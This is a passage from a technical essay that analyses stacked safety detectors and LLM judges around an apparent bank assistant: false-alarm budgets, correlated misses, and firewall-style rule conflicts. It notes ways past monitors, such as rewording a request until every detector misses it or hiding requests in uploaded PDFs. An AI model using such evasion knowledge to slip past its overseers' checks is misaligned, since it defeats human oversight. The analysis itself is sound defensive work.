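| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% | 10.6% | 75.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.8% | 90.5% | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 23.8% | 82.2% | 89.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 29.2% | 72.7% | 88.1 |

The company's larger guard flagged 9.8 percent of PHTest prompts, against 17.8 to 29.2 percent for three of the public guards. Llama Guard 4 flagged even fewer, but it was much worse at recognising harm. The company was testing its own product, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. The ranking also depends on the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the third-lowest false-alarm rate on PHTest and the highest on OR-Bench.

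Ordinary traffic produces fewer false alarms. In real, harmless text traffic, versions of *PGuard* (2026), a guard that monitors text and images, flagged on average 3.69 to 5.05 percent of users' messages and 2.32 to 2.80 percent of replies. Together, the bank's 30 detectors would refuse about three times the share of users' messages that PGuard flags, even though each detector is seven to ten times less likely to raise a false alarm. The comparison is rough because the traffic differs and a general guard wouldn't enforce the bank's own rules, such as the one against investment advice.

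### Setting a total budget and dividing it

The bank can first decide what share of legitimate messages it is willing to refuse, then set the detectors' thresholds to stay within that limit. A limit of 1 percent allows 9,990 refusals a day. Divided equally among 30 detectors, that is about 0.033 percent, or 333 refusals a day, for each. The combined rate can never exceed the sum of the individual rates, so the total stays within 1 percent however the detectors' errors overlap. If they overlap heavily, the total is well below 1 percent, and the thresholds are stricter than they need to be.

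Detectors miss more when they are allowed fewer false alarms. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a guard model caught 44.1 percent of bad behaviour at a false alarm rate of 2 percent, 38.8 percent at 1 percent, and 33.7 percent at 0.5 percent. The bank's detectors would need a fifteenfold cut, from 0.5 percent to 0.033 percent, so they would probably miss far more than 10 percent of harmful messages.

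An equal split of the false alarm budget is rarely best, because some detectors miss many more harmful messages than others when their thresholds rise. Suppose two detectors share a false alarm budget of 1 percent, and 100 harmful messages of each detector's type arrive each day. The first detector looks for threats against staff, which are easy to recognise. It catches 95 of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent and 96 at 0.5 percent. The second looks for investment scams, which are harder to recognise. It catches 70 at 0.5 percent and 80 at 0.9 percent. An equal split catches 166 harmful messages a day, while giving 0.1 percent to threats and 0.9 percent to scams catches 175.

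The unequal split misses one more threat and ten fewer scams, so it is better unless a missed threat does more than ten times as much harm as a missed scam. In general, the bank should keep moving budget between detectors until allowing one more false alarm would prevent the same amount of harm at each detector. Someone would have to compare harms handled by different departments, which is probably the main reason companies would settle for an equal split.

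Srivastava and Paul set one threshold on the combined score of all their detectors instead of dividing the false-alarm budget among them, because they considered the budget "a property of the decision". With a budget of 10 percent for flagging activity for review, three repetitions flagged 6.5, 7.6 and 7.2 percent of legitimate sessions. A stricter threshold for blocking had a budget of 1 percent, which two of the three repetitions exceeded, at 1.9 and 1.5 percent. This happened because many legitimate sessions shared the highest score, so the only threshold that stayed under 1 percent would have blocked nothing.

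The same system caught 26 percent of attacks with a review budget of 1 percent, 44 percent with either 5 or 10 percent, and 69 percent with 20 percent. Doubling the budget from 5 to 10 percent did not raise the catch rate, and the bank could learn this only by measuring the rate across the whole range of budgets.

Small budgets are also hard to verify. Suppose the bank scores *m* independent legitimate messages and sets a detector's threshold so that it fires only above the highest score among them. The chance that the detector's true false alarm rate is still above *α* is at most (1 − *α*) to the power of *m*. To bring that chance down to 5 percent, the bank needs

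*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *α*).

Gao uses this formula to show that a 5 percent budget requires at least 59 legitimate examples. A budget of 0.033 percent requires about 9,000, and someone has to confirm that each one is legitimate. A single threshold on a combined score, with a budget of 1 percent, requires only 299. This is a practical reason to set the total directly if the bank has few labelled messages.

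The guarantee also depends on future traffic resembling the sample. In one of Gao's tests, on agents that use software tools, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10 percent produced rates of 18.7 to 20.0 percent on new tasks.

### Counting by conversation

A customer usually sends several messages, and every message is another chance of a false alarm. The same formula applies, with messages in place of detectors. Gao calculates that a detector with a 5 percent false alarm rate per check will falsely flag 22.6 percent of tasks with five checks, 40.1 percent with ten, and 64.2 percent with twenty, if the errors are independent. For the bank, the share of legitimate conversations with at least one refusal would be:

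| Customer messages | One detector at 0.5% | Stack held to 1% | Stack at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 52.9% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 77.8% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 18.2% | 95.1% |

Without a false-alarm budget, the stack would interrupt more than half of all five-message conversations. If the bank also checked every reply, it would double the number of chances for a false alarm.

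False alarms within a conversation probably aren't independent. A widow closing her late husband's account might set off the self-harm detector with every message she sends. For the same rate per message, clustering means fewer conversations contain a false alarm, but the affected customers get several. The bank can't tell from the rate per message whether its false alarms cluster, so it also needs to measure false alarms per conversation.

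A false-alarm limit is much stricter when it applies per conversation than per message. With 30 detectors, a five-message conversation involves 150 checks. If refusals are limited to 1 percent of such conversations and that limit is split evenly across the checks, each detector can wrongly flag only about 0.007 percent of messages, or one in 15,000.

### When safeguards change each other's input

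These calculations all assume that a detector behaves the same way in the stack as when tested alone. That is true of detectors that only read a message and return a verdict. The assumption can fail if one safeguard changes the prompt or the model's behaviour.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured this on a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Five only inspect: two filters for unusual text, two probes, and a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The other two affect the reply. One is a system prompt that primes the model to refuse. The other makes four copies of the user's prompt, each with a tenth of the characters changed, gets a reply to each, and classifies the replies as refusals or answers. It then returns a reply from the larger group.

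Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard alone and then the whole stack on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones and 400 prompts from OR-Bench. They counted a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt got no answer, even if the model itself declined.

| | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Altered copies alone | 20% | 31% |
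| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Priming prompt alone | 39% | 86% |
| Refused with at least one safeguard, each run alone | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction from independence | 81% | 97% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

When the safeguards were run separately on the matched prompts, at least one of them refused 60 percent of the prompts, compared with the 81 percent expected if their refusals were independent. So the safeguards often refused the same prompts. But much of this overlap comes from Vicuna, which refuses 8 percent of the prompts without any safeguards. If those refusals count toward every safeguard's total and all the others are independent, the expected figure falls to about 68 percent. The actual 60 percent is closer to that, so the safeguards' own errors overlapped only moderately.

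The combined stack of seven safeguards refused all 60 prompts that at least one safeguard had refused when run alone, plus 23 that none had. If all seven had only inspected messages, the stack would have refused exactly those 60.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that affect the reply, one that primes the model to refuse and one that changes letters in copies of the question. For example, the model might answer a question about kitchen knives when either safeguard is used alone. With both active, it may decline most of the garbled copies, so the customer gets a refusal. Removing the guard model, which refused 26 percent by itself, only lowered the stack's refusal rate from 83 to 82 percent. This fits the explanation, though removing the two reply-changing safeguards would test it more directly.

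The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a modern assistant. Both models in the study, Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-chat, are old and small. Llama-2 refused half of the matched prompts without any added safeguards, and the full stack refused all of them, so the study couldn't measure how the safeguards interacted on that model. The prompts were also deliberately borderline. One probe, with a threshold meant to block 1 percent of general instructions, blocked 26 percent of the matched prompts. A bank's customers mostly ask about balances and lost cards, so the refusal rate for a bank's assistant should be far lower.

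The mechanism could still matter for a bank that adds cautionary instructions to the prompt or masks personal data before another detector reads the message. To find these refusals, the bank would have to run all the parts together on real legitimate traffic, because testing each part separately can't reveal them.

### Four defences around an agent's memory

Stacking defences can also have few side effects. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences for agents that store information from past conversations and can therefore be attacked by planting false information in their memory. Bhowmik measured the defences' side effects in normal use by running each setup three times on five long, harmless conversations.

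Three of the defences check each turn of the conversation before the agent stores anything. The first looks for eight suspicious text patterns, the second blocks turns that didn't come from the user, and the third uses a language model to flag suspicious turns. The fourth runs when the agent retrieves ten memories to answer a question. It uses a language model to check each memory and drops any that the model classifies as untrustworthy.

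| Defence | False alarms | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 0% of turns | 0% |
| Source check | 0% of turns | 0% |
| Suspicious-turn detector | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| Memory filter | 2.2% of memories | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | 4.5% |

The combined token overhead was the sum of the individual overheads. None of the setups made the agent's answers detectably less accurate, though the study was too small to rule out a loss of one or two percentage points. The source check could not fire because the test data didn't record where each turn came from, so the system treated every turn as the user's.

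The memory filter's false alarm rate was 2.2 percent per memory. With ten memories per question, 20 percent of questions would lose at least one if the mistakes were independent. The actual figure was 14.9 percent because the mistakes clustered. An annotator examined 50 of the dropped memories, and only two had final labels indicating good reason to distrust them. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases. An agent can often manage without one of its ten memories, but a customer whose message the bank refuses gets no answer.

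Combining the defences also caused a software fault. Each defence was built as a wrapper around the next, but the memory filter was written to access the memory store directly, so it failed on every question in the full stack. Bhowmik noticed the fault because the program crashed, and fixed it before the reported runs.

An earlier version of the code recorded a language model's verdict as "benign" or "trust" if the call kept failing. A detector that fails this way raises no false alarms, so it looks perfect on harmless traffic. The bank can guard against this by regularly sending the assembled stack a test message for each detector and checking that the right one fires.

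## Whether one detector catches what another misses

Any of the bank's 30 detectors can raise a false alarm on a legitimate message, but usually only one or two target a given harm. If the scam detector misses 10 percent of scams, detectors for card numbers, self-harm and investment advice will catch very few of those. Adding detectors therefore increases false alarms but leaves the miss rate for each harm about the same.

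The other 29 detectors stop a few scams by accident. If each fires independently on 0.5 percent of messages outside its subject, at least one fires on 13.5 percent of the scams that the scam detector misses. Across all 30 harms, these accidental detections would stop about 14 of the 100 harmful messages a day that would otherwise get through. Refusing 13.5 percent of all messages at random would stop just as many of them. When the wrong detector stops a message, the customer might also get the wrong prepared reply.

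To miss fewer scams, the bank needs a second detector that covers them, which could be another narrow detector or a classifier trained to recognise harm in general. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a broad classifier still recognised harmful prompts on four topics deliberately left out of its training data. *StepShield* removed each category of bad behaviour in turn from the examples in its language model's prompt, and the model's score for early detection, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.02 on average. A second detector helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

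### The joint miss rate

Suppose one detector misses a share *p*₁ of the harmful messages of some kind, and another misses a share *p*₂. The share that both miss is

*P*(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the detectors tend to miss the same messages, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no outcomes. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the formula is exact as long as both detectors check the same input.

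If the bank had two detectors for every harm, each with a miss rate of 10 percent, the correlation would determine how many of its 1,000 harmful messages a day got past both:

| Correlation | Both detectors miss | Harmful messages let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 73 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

A second detector helps whenever it catches harmful messages that the first misses, so it can be useful even if their misses are positively correlated. But if each detector misses 10 percent of harmful messages and the correlation between their misses is 0.43, the second misses 49 percent of the harmful messages that the first lets through.

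### Why separately built detectors miss the same cases

Engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. To guard against programming errors, they had separate teams write the same program and ran the versions side by side. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews a model by Eckhardt and Lee that explains why even teams that never communicate produce programs that fail on the same inputs.

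The model defines the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so the probability that both fail is the difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

*P*(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is the prediction if the programs fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is very unlikely in practice. When one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

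Two detectors can tend to miss the same scams even if neither copied the other and they learned from different data, because some scams are hard for both to detect. Suppose 90 percent of scams are obvious and each detector misses 3 percent of them, while the other 10 percent are subtle and each detector misses 73 percent of them. Each detector then misses 10 percent of scams overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both detectors miss 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.73², or 5.4 percent, of scams, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent across all scams. The correlation between their misses is 0.49, and nearly all the scams that get past both are subtle.

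Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the accepted programs on a million random tests. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

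At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 joint failures would have been expected. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at the computer's limited precision. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The researchers cautioned that they had tested only one problem and that their result didn't make multiple versions useless. Littlewood and colleagues note that groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs.

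Using different development methods can reduce the overlap in failures. In Littlewood and Miller's later version of the model, each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the covariance between the two methods' difficulties replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independence predicts. A very different second method can still be a bad choice if it is much less accurate. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how much failures overlap rather than assume independence.

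### Panels of language models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) examined whether language models from different companies make independent mistakes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. The last four models added only 0.22 of a vote, and at this correlation even an unlimited number of models would equal no more than 2.6 independent votes.

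These votes measure how reliable a majority is, but in the bank's stack a single alarm stops a message. Individually, the models were wrong on about 32 percent of pairs, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1 percent. If each error were a miss, using all nine would catch many more cases than using one, though far fewer than multiplying their error rates suggests. Language inference is a different task from detecting harm, so safety detectors need their own test.

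### Yang's test of agent safeguards

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) covers 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a file. Under the study's labels, a safeguard should block 560 of these actions, allow 379, and give a warning for 180. Yang leaves the warning cases out of both error rates.

The stack has five detectors. One checks only the text of the action and its description, using 174 patterns. The other four are language models acting as judges, namely GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude. Every detector can return allow, warn, block or review, where review sends the action to a human. In the main count, a miss is an action that should be blocked but gets an allow or a warn.

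The pattern matcher missed 13.4 percent of the 560 harmful actions, and Claude Opus missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.4 percent of the actions, and in fact both missed 7, or 1.3 percent. Claude Haiku also missed 10.5 percent. If its misses were independent of Opus's, both models would have missed about 1.1 percent of the actions, but both missed 29, or 5.2 percent.

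The joint miss formula gives the correlation between the two Claude models:

*ρ* = (0.0518 − 0.1054²) / (0.1054 × 0.8946) ≈ 0.43.

For the pattern matcher and Opus, the same calculation gives about −0.02, which is practically zero.

Yang also expresses the results as "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent detectors that would produce the same joint miss rate. If *g* is the geometric mean of the detectors' miss rates, the number of layers is

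*n* = ln *P*(all miss) / ln *g*.

Opus and Haiku together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent detectors (ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054), while the pattern matcher and Opus were equivalent to 2.06. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.21 and 1.57 independent detectors, and the pattern matcher plus one judge to between 1.80 and 2.13.

The layer count can overstate protection when detectors have different miss rates. Two detectors that miss exactly the same actions count as one layer, but the count rises above one if one detector misses everything the other misses and more. For example, if one detector misses 1 percent of actions and the other misses those same actions plus many more, for a total of 50 percent, the formula gives 1.74, although the second detector adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the minimum possible value next to each count.

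The gap between the two kinds of pair appeared again when Yang collected new verdicts from fixed versions of the Claude models, even though individual miss rates changed a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions in the main test, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the new one. But few actions got past both the pattern matcher and a judge, so the estimates for those pairs are imprecise. For the pattern matcher and Opus, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.72 to 2.48 layers. Yang found no correlation here, but the planned statistical test did not establish independence.

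### Other vendors and the role of difficulty

Using a second judge from another company helped little. Yang paired a DeepSeek model with the GPT and Claude judges on two of the three collections of actions, and these pairs were equivalent to 1.31 to 1.43 independent layers. Pairs of Claude models were equivalent to 1.21 to 1.32 in the main test. Two studies of other tasks found similar limits. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for online shopping, found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. All 21 judge configurations together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

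It isn't clear how much of the overlap comes from difficult cases and how much from similarities between the models. Yang measured an action's difficulty by how many of the other detectors missed it. Difficulty explained between 32 and 62 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on which detectors and which definition of a miss the measure used. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71 percent of the association between their safeguards to difficulty. Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement between people and found that it explained only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, but the sentences people disagree about may not be the ones models get wrong.

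Which detector a company should add next depends on why its current ones make the same mistakes. If language models share mistakes because of their training, a detector that works differently should catch many of them. If the text of a scam contains almost no evidence of fraud, any detector that reads only the text will probably miss it, and the company would do better to look at other evidence, such as the account's recent payments.

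### Measuring a detector by what it adds

A detector's miss rate alone is a poor guide to its value in a stack. Suppose the bank's scam detector misses 100 out of 1,000 scams, and the bank can add one of two others. Detector A misses 10 percent of scams, and its misses have a correlation of 0.43 with the existing detector's. Detector B misses 30 percent, independently of the existing detector. A would catch 51 of the 100 missed scams, and B would catch 70. B is the better addition even though it misses three times as many scams overall, provided it doesn't raise many more false alarms than A.

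Yang measured whether one detector catches what others miss by taking three judges, finding the harmful actions that all three missed, and counting how many of those an additional detector caught. The table adds up the results for all four ways of choosing three of the four judges, so the same action can count more than once.

| Addition to three judges | Miss rate alone | Extra catches if review is a miss | Extra catches if review is a catch |
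|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matcher | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Pattern matcher with extra cloud patterns | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 | 21 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The miss rates in the table count an action sent to review as a miss. Under that definition, the pattern matcher and the fourth judge had almost the same miss rate, but the pattern matcher added about four times as many catches. With all four judges running, 19 of the 560 harmful actions got through, and adding the pattern matcher reduced this to two.

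The extra cloud patterns reduced the pattern matcher's own misses from 78 to 62, or 20 percent, but the full stack caught nothing new because the judges already caught those actions. A team that measured only the detector's own score would have reported a clear improvement. This was only one set of patterns, and nearly all the newly caught actions came from one collection, so other additions could do better. The list of 50 patterns missed most harmful actions but still caught a few that the judges didn't.

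To use this measure, the bank would run each candidate on harmful messages that its current stack misses, to count the additional catches, and on legitimate messages that the stack allows, to count the additional false alarms. The additional false alarms can far outnumber the additional catches. Suppose the bank adds a broad guard to its 30 detectors. The guard misses 10 percent of harmful messages, has a correlation of 0.43 with the detector for each harm, and has a false alarm rate of 3.7 percent, near the low end of PGuard's range on real users' messages. It would catch about 51 more harmful messages a day. If its false alarms were independent of the other detectors', it would also stop about 32,000 more legitimate messages a day.

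Measuring what another detector would add gets harder as the stack improves. In Yang's data, only two harmful actions got past all five detectors, far too few to compare candidates for a sixth. A bank's stack also doesn't flag the messages it misses, so someone has to find them in customer complaints, fraud reports or random samples of allowed traffic.

### Whether sending a case to a human counts as a catch

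GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges and 3 for the pattern matcher. If review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4 percent of harmful actions and was easily the most accurate detector. Its miss rate rises to 9.8 percent, about the same as the others, if review counts as a miss.

Whether review counted as a catch or a miss changed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting it as a catch always made GPT-5.5 look better. GPT-5.5 then appeared far more accurate and seemed to share fewer mistakes with the other judges. As a fourth judge, it appeared to add 21 catches instead of 13. The advantage of using judges from different companies also looked about twice as large. On one collection, stacks that combined the pattern matcher with a judge clearly beat pairs of judges in 6 of 12 comparisons when review counted as a catch, but in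 all 12 when it counted as a miss.

The right count depends on what happens after the detector returns its result. Referring cases for review can prevent harm if trained staff examine every one before the action proceeds, but not if nobody is available and the action goes ahead after a delay. Even with staff, catching a harmful case depends on the reviewer's reliability, which Yang could not test without human reviewers. A company comparing detectors should therefore compute both counts and use the one that matches its staffing.

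### Overlap in false alarms

The best second detector to add to a stack would catch harmful inputs that the first misses, so that fewer get past both. Its false alarms would fall on the same harmless inputs as the first detector's, which keeps the stack's total number of false alarms down.

Yang found one pair of detectors whose false alarms overlapped more than expected by chance. On 246 harmless actions, the pattern matcher and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, 6 of them on the same actions. If the two detectors had been independent, they would have shared about one false alarm and together flagged about 13.3 percent of the actions. They actually flagged 28, or 11.4 percent. All six shared false alarms were on commands that looked like data theft or network probing. The other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the pattern matcher. Six cases are too few to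 say much about DeepSeek's models in general, and Yang treats the result only as an observation.

The judges' false alarm rates also varied much more than their correlations. In the main test, Haiku flagged 18 of the 379 actions it should have allowed, Opus flagged 16 and Sonnet flagged 4. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 6 of these actions (1.6 percent) in an early collection and 76 (20.1 percent) in a later one, although the recorded model version was the same. The later collection used smaller batches and delivered the actions as files. Presenting messages to a judge differently could therefore greatly change a bank's false alarm rate.

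The model can change too. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call. A company that relies on an outside model as a detector should save that name with every verdict, or it may be unable to explain a sudden change in its error rates.

### How far the results extend

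The pattern matcher had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions in this test, because its developers had tuned it on one and added missing patterns after seeing failures on the other. It missed about 6 percent of the harmful actions in each. On the third collection, which covers cloud accounts, databases and other areas its patterns weren't written for, it missed 46 of 87, or 52.9 percent. A detector with that miss rate would also miss about half of the harmful actions that another detector misses, even if their errors were independent.

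Yang also ran the pattern matcher and the three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team. All did badly: counting review as a miss, the pattern matcher missed 77 percent and the judges missed between 60 and 73 percent. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, and pairs with the pattern matcher scored 0.43 to 0.49. Combining different kinds of detector was still better than combining two judges, but the different kinds were no longer nearly independent, as they had been in the main test. Much of the remaining overlap came from code that was difficult for every detector.

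All the actions in the three main collections were also written as test cases, and nobody adapted them to evade these particular detectors. A real attacker can keep rewording a request until every detector misses it, so the combined detectors can do worse against an attacker than you would expect from their separate scores.

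## Contradictory and dead rules: what firewall research found

Even if every detector classifies its input correctly, a customer can get the wrong response if two rules contradict each other or one rule keeps another from ever taking effect. Network administrators have had this problem since at least the early 1990s with firewalls, which control what data may enter or leave a network.

### How a firewall rule list works

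Data travels through a network in packets, each with a header that gives its origin and destination. A firewall rule pairs a condition on the header with an action, either accept or deny. The condition usually covers five fields: the protocol (the type of connection), the source address and port, and the destination address and port. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine, such as 25 for email. Most firewalls compare each packet with the rules in order and apply the first one that matches. If none matches, the firewall applies a default action, which is deny on Cisco's PIX firewalls and is chosen by the administrator on Linux.

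*FIREMAN* (Yuan, Mai and colleagues, 2006), which describes a tool for checking firewall rules, gives an example with two rules. The first accepts all outgoing traffic from an office network. The second denies traffic from part of that network to port 3127, which a computer worm used as a back door. Each rule makes sense by itself, but the first accepts every outgoing packet before the firewall reaches the second, so the worm's traffic gets out.

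### Five anomalies within one list

*Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) sorts problems with firewall rules into five types of anomaly. The first four depend on which packets two rules match and whether their actions differ.

| Anomaly | What the rules match | Actions | Classed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | The earlier rule matches everything the later one does | Different | Error |
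| Generalization | The later rule matches everything the earlier one does, and more | Different | Warning |
| Correlation | The rules overlap, but each also matches packets the other doesn't | Different | Warning |
| Redundancy | One rule matches everything the other does | Same | Error |
| Irrelevance | The rule matches nothing that could reach this firewall | Any | Neither |

Suppose the bank's list starts with "refuse any mention of self-harm", followed by "give the crisis-line reply if the user speaks of their own self-harm". Every message that meets the second condition also meets the first, so the second rule never applies. This is called shadowing, and here it means the bank refuses to talk to customers in danger and never sends them the crisis line's number. The employee who wrote the second rule may believe for months that it works.

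Swapping the two rules fixes the problem and turns the pair into a generalization, with the crisis-line reply as an exception to a broad refusal. Administrators routinely write exceptions this way, so Al-Shaer and colleagues only issue a warning. The main danger is that someone later deletes the exception, and the broad rule silently applies to the messages it covered.

The customer who has lost his savings and wonders whether to sell his remaining shares is an example of correlation. His message triggers both "refuse requests for investment advice" and the crisis-line rule. Most requests for advice don't mention self-harm, and most messages about self-harm don't mention investments, so neither rule is an exception to the other. Which response he gets depends on the order of the rules in the list, and an employee can't predict it from the wording of either rule.

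A redundant rule can be removed without changing any decision. "Refuse tips on individual shares" is redundant if it comes below "refuse investment advice". If it comes above, it is redundant only if no rule in between makes an exception, such as "allow questions about the bank's own shares". Redundancy counts as an error because extra rules slow a firewall down. In the bank's system, a redundant rule might be the only one that uses a particular detector, so removing the rule would avoid running that detector. An employee could also delete one of the two rules and wrongly conclude that the assistant is now allowed to give share tips.

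A firewall rule is irrelevant if it covers traffic between two addresses whose route doesn't pass through the firewall. Similarly, a rule from the bank telling the assistant to send large share trades to a human would be irrelevant if the assistant had no tool for trading shares.

### When two filters disagree

Large networks often have several firewalls in a row, and a packet has to get past all of them. Al-Shaer and colleagues call the firewall nearer the packet's source "upstream" and the one nearer its destination "downstream". The bank has a similar chain if it uses an input filter for customers' messages, a tool gateway that checks each tool call, and an output filter for replies.

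Shadowing between firewalls means the upstream firewall blocks traffic that the downstream firewall accepts. Suppose the bank's input filter refuses any message that contains an account number, while its tool gateway allows transfers to an account the customer specifies. No customer can make such a transfer, and an employee who looks only at the gateway's rules will find nothing wrong.

The opposite case is spuriousness, where the upstream firewall accepts traffic that the downstream one denies. Unwanted packets then cross part of the network, making that part easier to flood. If the bank's input filter allows requests for investment advice but its output filter blocks the answers, the bank pays to generate replies that customers never see. The mismatch could do more damage if the assistant can use tools. The assistant might transfer money and the output filter might then block the confirmation,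 so the customer assumes the transfer failed and asks for it again.

Al-Shaer and colleagues also classify two firewalls' rules as redundant when the downstream one denies what the upstream one has already blocked, and as correlated when they partly overlap. Correlation between firewalls can cause trouble even if both rules have the same action. For example, if an input rule accepts anything from logged-in customers and a gateway rule accepts balance checks from anyone, the two together allow only balance checks by logged-in customers, a limit written in neither rule.

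These four anomalies cover every conflict between a pair of rules in two firewalls. The conditions of two rules can be related in six ways, and each rule can accept or deny, so there are 24 combinations. Al-Shaer and colleagues classify 15 of them as anomalies and show that the other nine are harmless.

Yuan and colleagues are more lenient. They call an inconsistency between firewalls a clear error only when a downstream firewall has a rule accepting packets that an upstream one blocks, because someone evidently wanted those packets to arrive. A stricter downstream firewall is often deliberate. For example, a company may let the public reach its web server but not its internal network. Denying the same traffic at both firewalls also keeps the network protected from it if the outer one fails.

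The lenient view fits an AI assistant better. A packet normally has the same content at every firewall, but the assistant's model generates new text in response to a customer's message. An output rule against investment advice therefore isn't necessarily redundant when the input filter has a rule on the same subject, because the model might give investment advice to a customer who asks only about savings accounts.

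FIREMAN also checks for packets that one route through the network blocks and another lets in. It treats every physical route as possible, because routes change when connections fail and attackers can sometimes alter them. The bank should likewise account for every way text can reach its assistant. If the input filter scans typed messages but not uploaded documents, a customer can put a forbidden request in a PDF.

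### Comparing rules two at a time

Al-Shaer and colleagues wrote a program that finds anomalies by arranging the rules in a policy tree. Each level stands for one field, such as the protocol or the source address, and each branch stands for a value of that field. A rule is a path from the root to an action at the end. The program first splits any ranges that partly overlap, so that two values of a field are always equal, nested or separate.

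The program then adds the rules one at a time and compares each with those already in the tree, field by field. If two rules have no values in common for at least one field, they can't match the same packet. If every field of the new rule is equal or narrower, the old rule covers the new one. If every field is equal or broader, the new rule covers the old one. If some fields are narrower and others are broader, the rules are correlated. After finding how the conditions are related, the program uses the rules' order and actions to identify the anomaly.

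A small policy of 30 rules has 435 pairs of rules, which are tedious to check by hand. The program checked 90 rules in at most about a quarter of a second on a 400-megahertz machine. It can also suggest where to put a new rule, below any narrower rule and above any broader one. When it finds an anomaly, it warns the administrator but doesn't change the policy, since the administrator may have a good reason for the anomaly.

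Comparing pairs misses rules that several others shadow together. Suppose the bank has these three:

1. Refuse investment questions from customers who are logged in.
2. Refuse investment questions from people who aren't logged in.
3. Allow questions about the bank's own savings bonds.

Rule 3 never takes effect, because the other two rules together cover everyone who might ask about savings bonds, logged in or not. Each covers only some of those people, so a pairwise check would report two correlations, which are only warnings, instead of one shadowed rule.

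### Checking whole lists

FIREMAN solves this by going through the list once while keeping track of three sets: the packets that earlier rules have accepted, *A*, those they have denied, *D*, and those that remain, *R*. For an accept rule that matches the set of packets *P*, the main cases are:

- If all of *P* is in *R*, the rule is fine.
- If none of *P* is in *R*, the rule is dead. It is shadowed if all of *P* is in *D*, and redundant if none of it is.
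- If only part of *P* is in *R*, FIREMAN checks for correlation, generalization and redundancy.

The tool then adds the packets in both *R* and *P* to *A*, removes them from *R*, and moves to the next rule. Deny rules work the same way with *A* and *D* swapped. After the first two rules in the bank's example, *D* contains every investment question, including all questions about savings bonds, so FIREMAN would report that rule 3 is shadowed.

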